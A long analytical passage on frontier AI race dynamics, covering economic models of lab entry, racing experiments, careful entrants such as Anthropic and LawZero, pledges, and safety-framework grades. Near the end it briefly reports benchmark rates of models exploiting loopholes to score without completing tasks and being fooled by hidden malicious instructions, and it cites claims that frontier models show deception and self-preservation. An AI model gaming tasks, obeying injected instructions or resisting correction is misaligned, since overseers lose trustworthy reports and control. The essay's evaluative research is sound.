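3. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. When all the laboratories are level, that chance is 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers it by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying by Π and dividing by the laboratory's expected payoff, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional loss of κ(*N* − 1)Π/(*N*(Π + *NB*)).

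The laboratory accepts the delay if the benefit in step 1 is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*).

Under a common rule on research shares, every laboratory would delay together. None would fall behind the others, so all of *V* would count and the condition would be *V* ≥ *r*.

Both terms on the right grow with *N*. With more laboratories, each one takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it could prevent, and more rivals could win the prize instead. In Gan's main example, *V* rises as laboratories do more research, so a higher threshold means a faster race. He sets *r* at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and Π at three times *B*.

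| Laboratories | *Nr* (% a month) | Prize term (% a month) | Threshold (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of race | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The third laboratory adds 22 percentage points to the risk and the fourth adds six. A fifth adds nothing, but only because the laboratories already spend just 5 per cent on safety and the rest on research. Under the common rule, the risk would be 6 per cent.

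These figures are based on assumptions, not measurements. Gan takes the 75 per cent from the same forecasting scenario as the 18 months, assumes the 50 per cent research share, and then chooses κ so that three laboratories will race at that speed. The middle row of the table is therefore an input, and the model calculates only how far the other two rows lie from it. The results are sensitive to κ, which nobody has observed. Halving κ would lower the risk with three laboratories from 75 to 49 per cent, slightly more than removing a laboratory would. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent instead of 75, the threshold for three laboratories would be 1.7 per cent a month. That is still about seven times the threshold under a common rule, but the common rule would then reduce the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

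The figures also assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many laboratories there are. Gan assumes this to isolate the change in incentives, but it is an odd assumption for a real entrant, which brings dangers of its own. If every laboratory instead carries a fixed hazard, one third of the three-laboratory total, the threshold is about 7.5 per cent for two laboratories, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four, so a fourth laboratory makes the others slightly more patient. But it also adds its own hazard. If all four kept their research at 50 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would be 84 per cent, and the small slowdown reduces that only slightly. In this version, most of the harm from the fourth laboratory comes from its own systems, and hardly any from its effect on its rivals.

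Because Gan fixes the safety share, his laboratories can't cut safety work, so the extra risk comes entirely from speed. He also tests the effect of forcing every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. The three laboratories respond by raising their research share to 75 per cent, at the expense of customers, and the risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. A stronger safety norm would therefore still be worth having, even though developers would offset part of the gain by going faster.

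Entry also affects whether one developer's restraint spreads. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, a small slowdown leads rivals to slow down too only if Π/*B*, the ratio of the prize to *B*, is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of laboratories. This is always true with two laboratories, but with three the prize has to be more than three times *B*, and with four more than eight times. In the main example, which has three laboratories, it is exactly three times, so rivals ignore a small slowdown. But if one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That reduction in risk is only about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three.

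### Whether the entrant brings its own resources

The two economic models treat an entrant's resources in opposite ways. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool of resources, so another firm leaves each with a smaller budget. In Gan's model, every laboratory brings its own compute, so the incumbents have as much as before. Extra firms raise the risk in both models, which is mildly reassuring for the theory.

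The arrival of a firm with new money can be treated as two steps. First, the existing pool is divided among more firms, which raises the danger in the fixed-pool model. Then every firm's budget is restored, which raises the danger further if the number of firms is above the critical number but lowers it if the number is below. So the model seems to imply that a rich newcomer increases the danger in a crowded field and could raise or lower it in a small one. It is hard to say which kind of field frontier AI is now, with three or four companies near the top and dozens of funded laboratories behind them.

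Most real entrants both divide existing resources and add new ones. A group of researchers who leave Google to start a company mainly divides existing talent. Meta and Musk brought tens of thousands of chips and a lot of money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and a government could do the same. But experienced researchers are scarce, and so are the best chips in any given year, so some of what a rich entrant buys leaves its rivals with less. An incumbent that loses staff or computing time this way has fewer resources for both speed and safety, and the models suggest that competition will lead it to protect speed. Over several years, the entrant's money should lead to more chips and more trained people, so the industry as a whole has more resources and can move faster, which is closer to Gan's case.

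### Experiments with people and with language models

These models assume that developers calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people race against each other in an online game. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. Each played a company with one competitor. In every round they chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned more. After the fifth round, the game had a one in five chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The larger the share of its choices that had been Unsafe, the more likely this was, up to a maximum of 60 per cent for some pairs and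 90 per cent for others.

The researchers had registered in advance the prediction that people facing the higher maximum would play more safely. They didn't. A separate test of each player's taste for gambling didn't predict their choices either. (The researchers later added a third group with a maximum of only 10 per cent. It seems to have played Unsafe somewhat more often, although the caption of the paper's own chart gives the opposite direction.)

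The rival's last move did predict an Unsafe choice. In the simpler of the statistical models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had done so, as one would expect if breaches of a safety norm spread by imitation. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. The effect is statistically significant in one version of the full model (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). The researchers looked for both effects only after their planned tests had failed, and neither result establishes cause.

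An important difference from AI development is that a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, so there is no shared catastrophe or other externality. Two players who both choose Unsafe also get 2 points each in a round, while two who both choose Safe get only 1 each, so mutual caution is worthwhile only if the lower chance of a setback makes up for the difference. The experiment is evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but it can't show what happens when a third player joins, because the game always has exactly two.

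*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of players, but used language models instead of people. In 180 races with three, four or five companies, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of rivals, and the two models differed from each other far more than either did across group sizes.

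This does not show that entry is harmless. Pham and colleagues point out that adding a player also changes the payoffs and the length of the instructions. By their payoff formula, if everybody plays Safe, each company earns a third of a point a round with three companies, earns nothing with four, and loses a fifth of a point with five. It is also somewhat unclear whether language models understand the game. A small model the team tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changes the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Other models were very sensitive to instructions. Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

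So no experiment has yet tested what one more competitor does. Researchers could fairly easily run one with people by adding a third player halfway through some of the races and keeping the payoffs the same.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who call AI an arms race often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this comparison with a model small enough to check by hand.

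Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence or to pause. A side that wins and keeps control of its AI gains *W*, and the other side loses *W*. The winner loses control with probability *q*, in which case both sides lose *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

If the rival builds, building is better than pausing by (1 − *q*)*W*, and the cost of doom cancels out. But if the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* and pausing is worth nothing. Pausing is then the better choice whenever

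*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. An agreement to pause can then hold without punishment as long as each side trusts the other to comply. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

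The post quotes two objections. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, thinks any arms-control agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it is too easy and a few months' lead could be decisive. Hunter Ash argues that deterrence can't work as it does with nuclear weapons, because building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, and the other side would have no way to retaliate. The post replies that the size of the loss from coming second doesn't appear in the threshold. That is correct for a side that is sure its rival will pause. But a side that doesn't fully trust its rival to pause has to weigh the chance of being left behind, so the size of the loss matters and Ash's worry still applies.

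Entry makes trust harder because, as with Askell and colleagues' payoffs, it adds another rival to be unsure about. Suppose *D* is nine times *W* and *q* is 20 per cent, well within the range where the race is a stag hunt. With one rival, pausing is the better choice if that rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. With two rivals who decide independently, and an equal chance of winning for everyone who builds, each rival must be at least about 65 per cent likely to pause. The race can therefore be a stag hunt, as the post argues, and still become more dangerous with each competitor.

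The post's argument has a further problem when applied to safety norms. In its model, restraint pays because one side's decision to build raises the risk so much, from zero to *q*. A developer deciding whether to test a model for two months or two weeks changes the total risk much less, but may gain several weeks on its rivals. Gan's laboratories are in that position. They lose everything in a catastrophe and face a 75 per cent chance of one, yet if they all promised to keep to the safest common pace, each would still gain by going a little faster. Developers who trusted each other might keep an agreement never to build superintelligence, but they could still go on cutting weeks from their testing, and a newcomer close behind them would give them a reason to.

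## When an entrant can lower the risk

The models in the previous section mostly treat an entrant as identical to existing competitors. But some of the best-known AI laboratories were started by people who thought that somebody would build very powerful AI whatever they did, and that things would go better with a careful organisation among the leaders.

### The case for a careful newcomer

A careful developer with a successful product shows that thorough testing doesn't ruin a business, so rivals lose an excuse for testing less and regulators have an example to cite. It can also study dangerous behaviour that appears only in the strongest models, which outsiders usually can't inspect closely. OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2018 statement of principles, the Charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. Other supporters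 of new entrants worry more that one company might end up controlling a technology that could dominate an economy or decide a war, and they see a second company as some check on it.

But a newcomer can do most of this only by getting close to the leaders, which gives them a reason to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer that joins to reach AGI first may help create the race it feared. Supporters can answer that the race already exists and that one careful participant hardly changes its speed. Who is right depends on how rivals react to the newcomer.

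*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers some support to each side. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed, while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. Firms find it easier to keep to a moderate pace if they give any weight to society's losses as well as their own, which supports the case for developers that care about those losses. But in a version where danger rises in proportion to the distance ahead, both firms may still race even if safety knowledge grows almost as fast as technology can. A laboratory that greatly sped up safety research would therefore not necessarily end the race. Gan cites a similar two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a moderate pace harder to sustain. A careful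 entrant that works in secret may therefore lose part of the benefit of being careful.

### A public project that puts safety first

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer the most direct theoretical support for a careful entrant. They find that cautious public entry can improve welfare "in some environments". According to the summary from the Harris School of Public Policy, a government-sponsored project that ranks safety above speed could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. The school adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

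Some invented numbers show how each effect might work. Suppose two private firms are equally fast, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it won. A government then funds a project that is half as fast as either firm and would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it won. If the chance of winning is proportional to speed, the public project has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and the overall risk falls from 30 to 25 per cent (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5). But the firms may respond to the new rival by hurrying. If that raises their own risk above about 36 per cent, the overall risk will be higher than it was without the project.

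The effect on private firms could also be the opposite. In the previous section's example, a winner gains 100 if all goes well, and a catastrophe is worth −400 to everybody. At a 30 per cent risk, winning is worth −50 and losing to an equally dangerous rival is worth −120. Losing to the public project is worth only −20, since its risk is 5 per cent. A firm with no other rival would then prefer to lose, and it could stop rushing.

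A second private firm spoils this. A firm that slows down gives up some of its chance of winning to each competitor, in proportion to their speeds. Let *v* be the public project's speed divided by the other private firm's. Apart from any value in delay itself, the firm stops wanting to win only if

(−120 − 20*v*)/(1 + *v*) > −50,

which means that *v* must be more than 2⅓. A public project half as fast as the private firms is nowhere near that. It does make losing a little less bad, so the firms have slightly less reason to rush, but they still want to win. And if the private firms' own risk is below 20 per cent, winning is worth something to them, and no public project is safe enough to make them prefer losing.

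To lower the risk, a cautious public project probably has to be both fast and safe, and its rivals have to believe that it will stay safe even when it is about to lose. This would be hard for any organisation. The project would also do better to find new chips and staff than to take them from private firms, which would probably cut safety work to maintain their speed.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for somebody else to try

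Competition doesn't always make developers hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that each already have an AI system and must decide when to release it. The paper uses "entry" to mean the date of deployment, so "insufficient entry" means too few early releases rather than too few companies.

Each system is unsafe with probability λ. A firm can release in the first period, or test privately and decide in the second whether to release. A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm *L* in liability. If both systems are safe and only one firm released early, that firm keeps a share *k* of the market in the second period, where *k* is more than half. Early release reveals whether a system is safe, and because the two systems may share flaws, the rival learns something about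 its own. The correlation ρ between the two systems' risks runs from 0, when the risks are unrelated, to 1, when the systems are either both safe or both unsafe.

Suppose first that tests are perfect. A firm that releases early and alone can expect (1 − λ) − λ*L* in the first period. With λ = 0.55 and *L* = 1, this is a loss of 0.10. Waiting costs the two firms nothing as a pair, since the tests will tell them all they need to know. But a firm that goes first gains in the second period, if both systems turn out to be safe, by

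(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½),

when both periods count equally. With ρ = 0.8, this is about 0.40 × (*k* − ½).

| Early firm's later market share (*k*) | Gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.08 | Both wait or both release early, depending on what each expects |
| 80% | 0.12 | Both release early |

In the middle row, the gain from releasing early alone isn't worth a loss of 0.10. But if the rival is releasing early anyway, the two firms split the market and the loss, so each loses only 0.05. Each then releases because the other does, although both would be better off waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

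Now suppose that tests catch only three quarters of unsafe systems, that the two systems are certain to share any flaw, that λ is 0.6, and that *k* is 60 per cent. Each firm expects 0.10 if both release early and about 0.07 if both wait. But if only one releases early, the firm that waits expects 0.16, because it learns from its rival's experience, and the rival expects only 0.04. So neither releases early, and each expects less than if both had.

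The main influences are therefore the danger and the advantage of going first, while better testing has no consistent effect. When Choi and colleagues set *L* to 1 and weight the two periods equally, the firms race to the bottom at a λ of one half. As λ rises, the race gives way to too little early release, and at about 73 per cent no firm would release early even if the firms coordinated. When λ is below two thirds, a larger first-mover advantage can turn too little early release into a race.

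"Too little" here is relative to the two firms' joint profit. If a catastrophe would do great harm and the two periods matter equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. In that case, the public benefits if both firms hold back because each wants the other to go first. This assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe system after one period. If it couldn't, the firm that released early would learn of the danger too late to use the information, though its rival could still benefit from it.

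The model doesn't cover the arrival of a third firm, but its results suggest that how an entrant builds its systems matters. If ρ falls from 0.8 to 0 in the first example, the gain from going first at *k* = 80 per cent drops from 0.12 to 0.06, and an early release by both firms is no longer inevitable. An entrant with a new method might therefore reduce the pressure, while one that distils a rival's model probably inherits some of its flaws. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight AI because it weakens first-mover advantages. They also attribute the similarity of modern systems to the practice of adapting a few common models. Open weights make that easier, so the net effect of such support is unclear.

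### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, nearly two years after Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Several founders, including Elon Musk, feared that Google alone would control the most powerful AI. Sam Altman wrote to Musk that year that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message became public years later in a lawsuit between the two men.

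The plan achieved its own aim, in that Google is no longer alone at the frontier. OpenAI also set an early example of caution in 2019, when it released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months because it worried about misuse. But competing with Google required more money than donors would give, and in the same year OpenAI created a profit-seeking arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

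The charge that OpenAI sped up the race rests mainly on ChatGPT. Google already had chatbots but had been slow to offer them to the public. Within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Google announced a competitor, Bard, and merged its two main AI laboratories. Microsoft's chief executive said he wanted people to know his company had made Google dance. Someone else might have released a similar product a year or two later, so OpenAI is probably more to blame for the timing of the race than for the race itself.

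*Are you really in a race?* describes a similar risk in the weapons programmes of the 1940s and 1950s, when well-meaning Americans joined races against rivals who had decided not to compete. This case differs slightly because Google really was developing AI. But Google's research ambitions did not prove that it would rush its products to market, and the founders argued as if the arrival of powerful AI were more or less fixed.

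### Anthropic and the spread of scaling policies

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 because, according to Choi and colleagues, they were dissatisfied with how OpenAI handled safety. They argued that serious safety research needed frontier models and that a company at the frontier could influence others to adopt better practices. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in 2022 but held it back from the public until March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the rush to release chatbots.

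Anthropic's strongest claim to have improved the industry is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first frontier safety framework. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar policies.

Anthropic wasn't the only reason these policies spread. METR had been promoting the idea before Anthropic adopted it, and the British government had asked developers to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Still, it must have been easier for a government to ask developers for something a competitor had already done. The more demanding commitments spread less widely than the documents themselves. Only eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey set conditions for halting development, and in February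 2026 Anthropic loosened its own commitment to pause.

Critics say that Anthropic also gave OpenAI a close rival. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it claimed better scores than GPT-4 on a range of tests, and some people who had understood that the company would not push the frontier felt misled. Anthropic's founding may also have left OpenAI with fewer cautious people. Choi and colleagues cite the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 as evidence of persistent internal pressure to put safety second. The part of his letter they quote is vaguer. He wrote of pressures "to set aside what matters most", which he had also seen in himself and in society generally.

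The scaling policies committed several developers to tests and safeguards that they might otherwise have adopted later or not at all. This is the best evidence so far that a careful entrant can change a safety norm. But the benefit is easy to overrate because the policies are public, while any harm from Anthropic speeding up the race would be harder to see, spread over many small decisions at other companies.

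### Safe Superintelligence and LawZero

After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, so it wouldn't have to rush to meet quarterly targets or match rival launches. So far it has had little visible effect on other developers' practices. It publishes little, so other developers have few practices to copy and can't easily tell whether they need to hurry. Sutskever also said in a November 2025 interview that the plan might change, partly because it could be valuable for people to see powerful AI in use. The criticism that the company adds to the race is mostly about the future, but it is already using its billions in funding to buy chips and hire researchers for another attempt at superintelligence.

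People who had helped found or run OpenAI later started Anthropic and Musk's xAI, so dissatisfaction with one laboratory has repeatedly produced another competitor. The founders may have been right about the laboratory they left, but each new company still had to raise money, hire scarce researchers and keep up with competitors, and those needs pushed it towards the behaviour its founders had objected to.

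LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, tries to escape that pressure through its legal form and choice of product. According to BetaKit, it has obtained 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero argues that the world needs a different kind of system because today's frontier models show signs of deception and self-preservation. It is building "Scientist AI", which would monitor AI agents (systems that act on their own) and block dangerous actions. If this works, other developers could adopt it without LawZero having to outcompete them.

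It is too early to credit LawZero with changing practice elsewhere, and there is little reason to think it has sped up the race much. Its government money comes to less than 4 per cent of Safe Superintelligence's reported $8 billion, even before conversion from Canadian dollars. But a good monitor might make companies more willing to release agents they would otherwise have held back. LawZero says its structure protects it from both government and market pressure, yet Canada's AI minister has praised the project for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A government with that aim may eventually want a competitor to the American models.

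### A promise to stop competing

A laboratory could also lower the risk by leaving the race. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

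The model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why this could help. In the previous section's example, the chance of disaster was 80 per cent when the leader was only 0.1 ahead of the runner-up. If the runner-up joins the leader and the third team is 0.4 behind, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

The promise depends on OpenAI recognising such a project and admitting that it is both safer and ahead. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with it about safety, so the two companies are unlikely to agree on which of them deserves help. The wording also lets OpenAI decide whether the promise applies. Investors who backed OpenAI to win would presumably object to its helping a rival, and competition authorities might too. If a third developer is close behind, the merged team would still have to hurry.

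Whether an entrant lowers the risk can also depend on what competitors know about each other's progress. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) cites work in which a competitor that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk, and other work in which a competitor that overestimates its rival spends too much on capability. A laboratory can therefore react to the same news of a rival's progress by withdrawing or by rushing, depending on how far behind it thinks it is. Askell and colleagues also point out that AI development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which case there would be no single moment when OpenAI should give the help it promised. OpenAI doesn't appear to have acted on that promise so far.

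### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

A leader could instead share knowledge with a potential entrant in exchange for its agreement not to enter. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that pursue a transformative AI. Each can do research, which costs money, sometimes produces a useful discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any new discovery might be the transformative one, which brings lasting benefit to the state that makes it and lasting harm to the other.

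Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. While the bargain holds, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the expected number of accidents per period halves because only one side is experimenting. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently.

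Paying the laggard not to race wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal, which gives the leader a reason to keep to it.

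Whether the bargain holds depends on the gap between leader and laggard and on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out even without a deal. If they are worth more, the laggard will always want to do research unless the leader shares, and the leader may share only with a rival close enough to be dangerous. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the bargain works only at a gap of two discoveries, because the laggard would rather race at a gap of one and the leader would rather not share at a gap of three or more. High stakes can help because they give the leader more reason to share, even if sharing removes only a small chance of losing. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, though, no gap prevents a race.

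Stafford and Trager say the two states don't need perfect monitoring, and they extend the model to cases where each state sees the other's actions only imperfectly. Other assumptions are harder to accept when the model is applied to AI companies. One is that the laggard takes on no accident risk from knowledge the leader has already tried, but a method that one company uses safely can be dangerous when another uses it. The model also has only two players, while a real leader would have to satisfy dozens of laboratories, any of which could refuse. The laggard must also accept that the leader will get transformative AI first, which is what OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent in 2015.

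A company that can catch up by distilling a leader's model or downloading open weights already gets much of what the leader would offer without promising anything in return, so it has less reason to make a deal. A laggard that stopped its frontier research would probably lose its best researchers to companies that continued theirs. Its threat to resume the race would then become less credible, and the leader would have less reason to keep sharing.

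## How safety norms reach entrants, and where they do not

Anthropic's founders had firm views on safety before they founded the company. Most entrants begin with other priorities and pick up existing norms later, if at all, from new hires, pledges they sign, customers, investors, critics or the law. Several of these influences don't reach developers in China or neolabs without a product.

### Staff, industry bodies, customers and investors

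Researchers who change employers take their working habits with them. Someone who has run dangerous-capability tests at one laboratory can probably set up similar tests at the next. But entrants mostly compete for people who can make models more capable, and a skilled training engineer may never have written a risk assessment. xAI's founding team came largely from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Three years later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. DeepSeek has mostly hired young researchers trained in China, so few of its staff have brought habits from American laboratories.

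Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly to agree on good practice. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the members had written a common definition of red teaming (a structured search for a system's harmful capabilities) and were working on a way to tell each other about dangerous capabilities they discovered. That information could save an entrant from having to discover the same dangers itself. But the founders limited membership to organisations that already develop and deploy frontier models, so a newcomer can join only once it has roughly caught up. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, while xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers remained outside.

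Business customers can ask for evidence of safety before they buy. Zico Kolter, who co-founded the AI testing company Gray Swan, says a firm that itself hosts an open-weight model wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A neolab with nothing to sell has no customers to ask for such evidence, but its investors could set safety conditions. However, these investors have usually put in money because they want fast progress or are drawn to a famous founder.

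Some customers, such as militaries, may weaken safety norms. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. These incumbents moved towards the position of two entrants, xAI and Mistral, which were already looking for defence partnerships.

### Joint pledges

According to METR, four more companies have joined the sixteen that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025. The other eight included Mistral and three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as Inflection and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which had both stopped competing at the frontier. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded a month after the summit,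 did not sign either, and a one-off pledge has no obvious way to bring in companies that start later.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 has fewer signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia), but they include two important entrants. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls to monitor its models, gives an internal team the power to check those controls, works with an independent outside auditor, and has an independent board committee oversee the results. The controls should also prevent AI systems from unintentionally hacking into other systems.

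*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but didn't sign. No Chinese developer, European developer or neolab signed either. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan adds that companies don't have to publish the audit results and may develop as fast as they like. In his model, audits that made safety research more productive would lower the risk, but the laboratories would respond by racing faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of that reduction.

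CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. An auditor hired in the last week of December can't have examined much by then, so the first reviews will mostly show whether the companies have set up the required bodies.

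### What the published frameworks contain

METR checks each of the twelve frameworks for nine elements. One is elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that brings out everything it can do. The counts below are totals of METR's findings for each company.

| Company | Elements present | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | Nothing |
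| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment; elicitation |
| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; elicitation; timing of tests |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; security of model weights; conditions for halting development; elicitation |
| Nvidia | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; elicitation; timing of tests |
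| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment or development; elicitation; timing of tests |

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, has a framework as complete as OpenAI's by this count, so a newcomer from outside the original group can adopt the whole template. Magic, a coding start-up, is the only company on the list that closely resembles a neolab.

The count shows what a document covers, not how strict it is. Meta's framework, for instance, assesses a model by how far it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same dangerous help, Meta's model may no longer be unique, and a strict reading would let Meta release it. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks focus more on risks in particular applications than on catastrophes.

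The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable replacement. An entrant that copied these companies' commitments in 2026 would therefore have promised less than one that did so in 2024.

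### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index to put companies' reputations at stake, hoping to counteract the pressure to cut safety work. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts volunteered to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, with a cut-off of 3 June. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas.

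| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | F | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Not graded |

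Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta improved, and four got worse. This is weak evidence that public grades make companies behave better, although the companies might have slipped further without the grades. The three companies that have led the field for years also have the three best grades. This may be because they are more careful, or because they have had longer to write the documents that reviewers look for.

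xAI, which has published a framework, got a D in that area, only slightly better than the D− for Z.ai and Alibaba, which have not. The reviewers gave the two Chinese companies some credit for the regulations they operate under. Mistral got an F, although it also operates under regulation in the EU.

The grades depend heavily on judgement. Reviewers choose their own weights within each area, and the institute publishes only averages, so readers can't tell whether reviewers agreed on a C or were split. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and some of its reviewers have publicly called for a slowdown. That doesn't make them wrong, but a different panel might have given higher grades. The index covers none of the dozens of neolabs.

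eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, measures that more directly. One of its 17 benchmarks counts how often a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without really completing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 per cent of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1 per cent, against 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse, at 62.8 per cent, as iAfrica reports. Yet when attackers hid malicious instructions in the material a model was reading, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to fool, at 2.3 per cent, and an open Nvidia model the easiest, at 94.3 per cent.

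A long-established developer with a complete framework can still release a model that cheats more often than xAI's. The tracker supports the index on OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not consistently rank incumbents above entrants.

### xAI: a norm adopted late

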